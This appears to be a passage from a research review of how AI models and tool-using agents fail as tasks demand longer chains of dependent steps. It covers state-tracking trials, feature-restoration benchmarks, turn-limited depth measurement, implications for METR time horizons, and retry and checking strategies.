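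The 6,000 trials used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a DeepSeek chat model, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3. None was a specialised reasoning model and none had tools, but all five wrote out the state after each step. The table gives the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The fitted columns assume a constant success rate per step.

| Task | Fitted success per step | Fitted length at 50% | Measured at 5 steps | Measured at 50 steps |
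|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 98.7% | 53 steps | 98% | 55% |
| Grid | 92.9% | 9.4 steps | 58% | 10% |
| Alliances | 86.3% | 4.7 steps | 35% | 5% |

Chapra and colleagues describe a gradual decline on the variables and the grid and a collapse on the alliances. The grid belongs closer to the alliances, since the fitted length at which Claude succeeds half the time on the grid is under ten steps. A constant error rate per step also fits the grid poorly. It predicts 48% success at ten steps and 2.5% at 50, but Claude achieved 25% and 10%, so success fell faster at first and then more slowly than predicted.

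All five models did badly on the alliances, failing 1,953 of 2,000 attempts. Chapra and colleagues suspect the architecture, because a transformer has no separate store for each agent's relationships. But a step in this task can involve much more work than a step in the others. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and one new relationship can change many of them, so five steps may require more than 200 judgments. Prompt layout also mattered. At 15 steps, Claude got none of 20 problems right with the standard prompt or when told to restate every belief after each step. With a label for each agent's position, it got 20% right, which suggests that some of the difficulty was keeping orderly records.

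The written steps contained an error in 14.5% of correct answers, and in 56% of Claude's few correct answers on the alliances. Final scores therefore overstate how reliably the models completed the chain.

Chapra and colleagues say reasoning models or tools might move the ceiling, but they have not yet tested either. A short program can work out all the implied alliances exactly, so an agent that could write and run code would probably avoid most of these errors. The experiment measured how well models from 2024 and early 2025 tracked a changing state in text, and it is weak evidence about agents in late 2026.

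### Restoring dependent features with tools

Newer agents with tools still do worse on longer chains. In *ProgramDistill*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed features from 26 web applications and asked agents to restore them. The agent could use a complete version in a browser but couldn't read its code. It also had a command line, a file editor and a search tool. The removed features depended on each other. For example, in a project-planning application, a user must create a board before adding a card, and add a card before editing it. Restoration depth is the number of features to restore along such a chain, and a task counts as solved only if the whole chain works.

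Nine models attempted 300 tasks with depths from 1 to 8. Their mean success rate fell from 83.4% at depth 1 to 23.1% at depth 8. The table shows the three best models. Its last column gives the success rate expected at depth 8 if each feature failed independently at the rate measured at depth 1.

| Model | Depth 1 | Depth 8 | Depth 8 with independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 64% | 100% |
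| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 32% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 32% | 51% |

The decline for Opus 5 and Sol is much steeper than independent failures would produce. Astra's result is less clear, because a perfect score on 50 single-feature tasks does not mean it never fails. If Astra had a 94.6% chance of restoring each feature, it would have about a 6% chance of a perfect score on those 50 tasks, and independent failures would give a score of 64% at depth 8. There were only 25 tasks at depth 8, so all of these figures are imprecise.

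Longer prompts explain little of the decline in success. The median prompt grew from 47,500 tokens at depth 1 to 107,500 at depth 8. Most of that growth came by depth 4, but success kept falling afterwards. Among runs whose prompts averaged 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, the success rate fell from 82.6% at depth 1 to 24.2% at depth 8. Within a given depth, runs with longer prompts did only slightly worse.

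The deeper tasks were also much larger. At depth 8, agents had to restore 9.3 times as many lines of code as at depth 1, but they took only about twice as many steps. For each feature, they looked at the complete application about 8 times instead of 35, and at their own version about 7 times instead of 28. They may have failed partly because they gave each feature too little attention. Kim and colleagues did not test whether agents would do better if made to check every feature as carefully as they check a single one, so the results do not separate the effect of depth from the effects of the amount of work and of how agents allocate their effort.

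In a harder test, three models had to rebuild twelve whole applications from an almost empty project. Astra reproduced 49% of the multi-feature workflows, Opus 5 29% and Sol 21%. Kim and colleagues had Astra classify 977 failures on single features. In 59% of them, the agent had never looked at the missing behaviour in the complete application. Most of these failures therefore came from incomplete exploration rather than mistakes that accumulated along a chain.

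### Measuring depth by limiting turns

Huang and colleagues estimate depth using turn limits, which work only if the agent can combine commands. They checked this on artificial tasks in which each of ten steps needed the answer to the previous one. When a file listed all ten steps from the start, both models they use for measurement finished within three turns by writing a script that passed each answer to the next step. In a control task, the instructions for each step were encrypted with the previous answer, so the agent had to read each answer before continuing. No model finished six such steps within three turns.

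Most of the automatically generated tasks in the audit were shallow, meaning that an agent rarely has to respond to anything unforeseen. On tasks that the main model could solve in a single turn, it wrote about twice as many tokens when limited to one turn as it did without the limit, because it had to reason about what the computer might contain instead of checking.

The measure also depends on the agent's software, which in this study showed at most 10,000 bytes of output per turn and waited at most 60 seconds for a command. A slow installation can therefore add turns without making the task harder to think through. Some of the deepest tasks written or reviewed by people were deep partly for this reason.

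Even so, depth predicted difficulty better than the number of turns agents normally take. Across 105 tasks that people wrote or reviewed, depth had a rank correlation of −0.31 with other models' success rates after adjustment for the amount of work. The usual number of turns had a correlation close to zero after adjustment for depth. Only tasks that were both deep and large had clearly lower success rates. Tasks with just one of these properties were no harder than tasks that were neither deep nor large.

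Huang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on records of agents working through the team's own deep tasks. Its success rate rose from 2.6% to 4.9% on one existing benchmark of command-line tasks and from 3.4% to 9.1% on another. These scores are still very low, but the gains of 2.3 and 5.7 points are larger than the 0.9 points that Guo and colleagues obtained on permutation puzzles with a model of the same size.

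*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* examines how agents fail as tasks get longer, using more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. The researchers lengthened operating-system and database tasks by inserting required steps, which adds depth. They lengthened web and simulated robot tasks by joining separate tasks, which mainly adds work. Planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a condition in the instructions, dominated in longer tasks. Both can arise without a deep chain, because an agent with several separate goals must also remember them all.

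A language model classified the cause of each failure. On a sample of 40 runs, it agreed well with human experts (κ = 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The experts agreed less well with each other (κ = 0.61), so the causes are not sharply distinct.

### What this implies for METR's tasks

METR measures task length in human working time, which combines serial depth with the total amount of work. One METR task, working out a data-conversion rule from examples, takes a person 56 minutes, but an agent could probably read the examples in one turn and write the script in the next. Another, making a trading simulator 30 times faster, takes a person eight hours and probably requires many rounds of changing the program and measuring its speed. Both tasks count towards the same time horizon, although only the second is likely to require a long chain of dependent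 steps.

METR excludes bundles of separate problems, but this does not guarantee serial depth. A large program can be a single connected task and still need few observations if the agent can foresee how its parts will behave. The suite may therefore contain long tasks that involve a lot of work but little depth. If so, a horizon of a work week would be better evidence of how much an agent can build than of how long it can debug an unfamiliar system.

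Results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash suggest the difference could be large. It solved 37 of 39 tasks sampled from the human-written benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 in at least one of two attempts. On Huang and colleagues' tasks, which had a median depth of 40 turns, it solved 54 of 105. The comparison exaggerates the effect of depth, because the Terminal-Bench sample left out tasks that no model had solved, and the deep tasks also required about seven times as many lines of commands.

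METR could apply the same method to its own suite by running each task under a series of turn limits. If success depended strongly on depth among tasks that take humans the same amount of time, forecasters would need to estimate how deep month-long tasks are. If depth made little difference, the current method of extrapolating from human time would be safer. Adding deep tasks to the long end of the suite would lower the measured horizons of the newest models even if their abilities were growing at the same rate as before.

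### Voting, checking and dividing a chain

Sinha and colleagues had the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 keep a running total, answering each turn many times, and took the most common answer. This used as many tokens as written reasoning would have, but accuracy rose only slightly and stayed far below what written reasoning achieved. Parallel agents can finish divisible work sooner, as in the program-repair experiments described earlier, but voting at each step did not much lengthen the chain of dependent steps the model could complete.

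Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total before each new addition. Gemma 3 models did better at first but used up their context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, because they sometimes made new mistakes while checking. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, since fewer old errors remained in its context. This is possible with a running total because the latest value contains everything the next step needs, but a software project has no such summary.

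Kim and colleagues describe a related problem in the rebuilt web applications. After their last change to a workflow, agents confirmed that the program ran or that a similar feature worked, but did not rerun the workflow itself, which was still failing. In one case, an agent tested creating and exporting a résumé but missed a fault in importing one.

Reliable outside checks would help more. Huang and colleagues divide their deep tasks into three to six segments, and software grades each segment before the next begins. The agent doesn't see its grades, and the run stops at the first failure, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much retrying a failed segment would help. The last two columns give estimates for six-segment tasks, based on the measured success rates and assuming equal segments and independent attempts.

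| Model | Success per segment | All six segments passed | Segments run per success, restarting the whole task | Segments run per success, retrying only the failed segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88% | 47% | 9.6 | 6.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74% | 16% | 19.6 | 8.1 |

Retrying only the failed segments would save Sonnet 5.5 about 30% of the work and GLM-5.3-Flash almost 60%. Dividing a task therefore helps a weaker agent more, if someone can write a reliable check for each part.

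The saving would be smaller if an agent kept failing on the same segment. Six models each attempted 90 of the deep tasks twice, and 29 of those tasks went unsolved in every attempt. A check on those tasks would show where an agent had gone wrong, but the same agent might well fail at the same point if it tried again.
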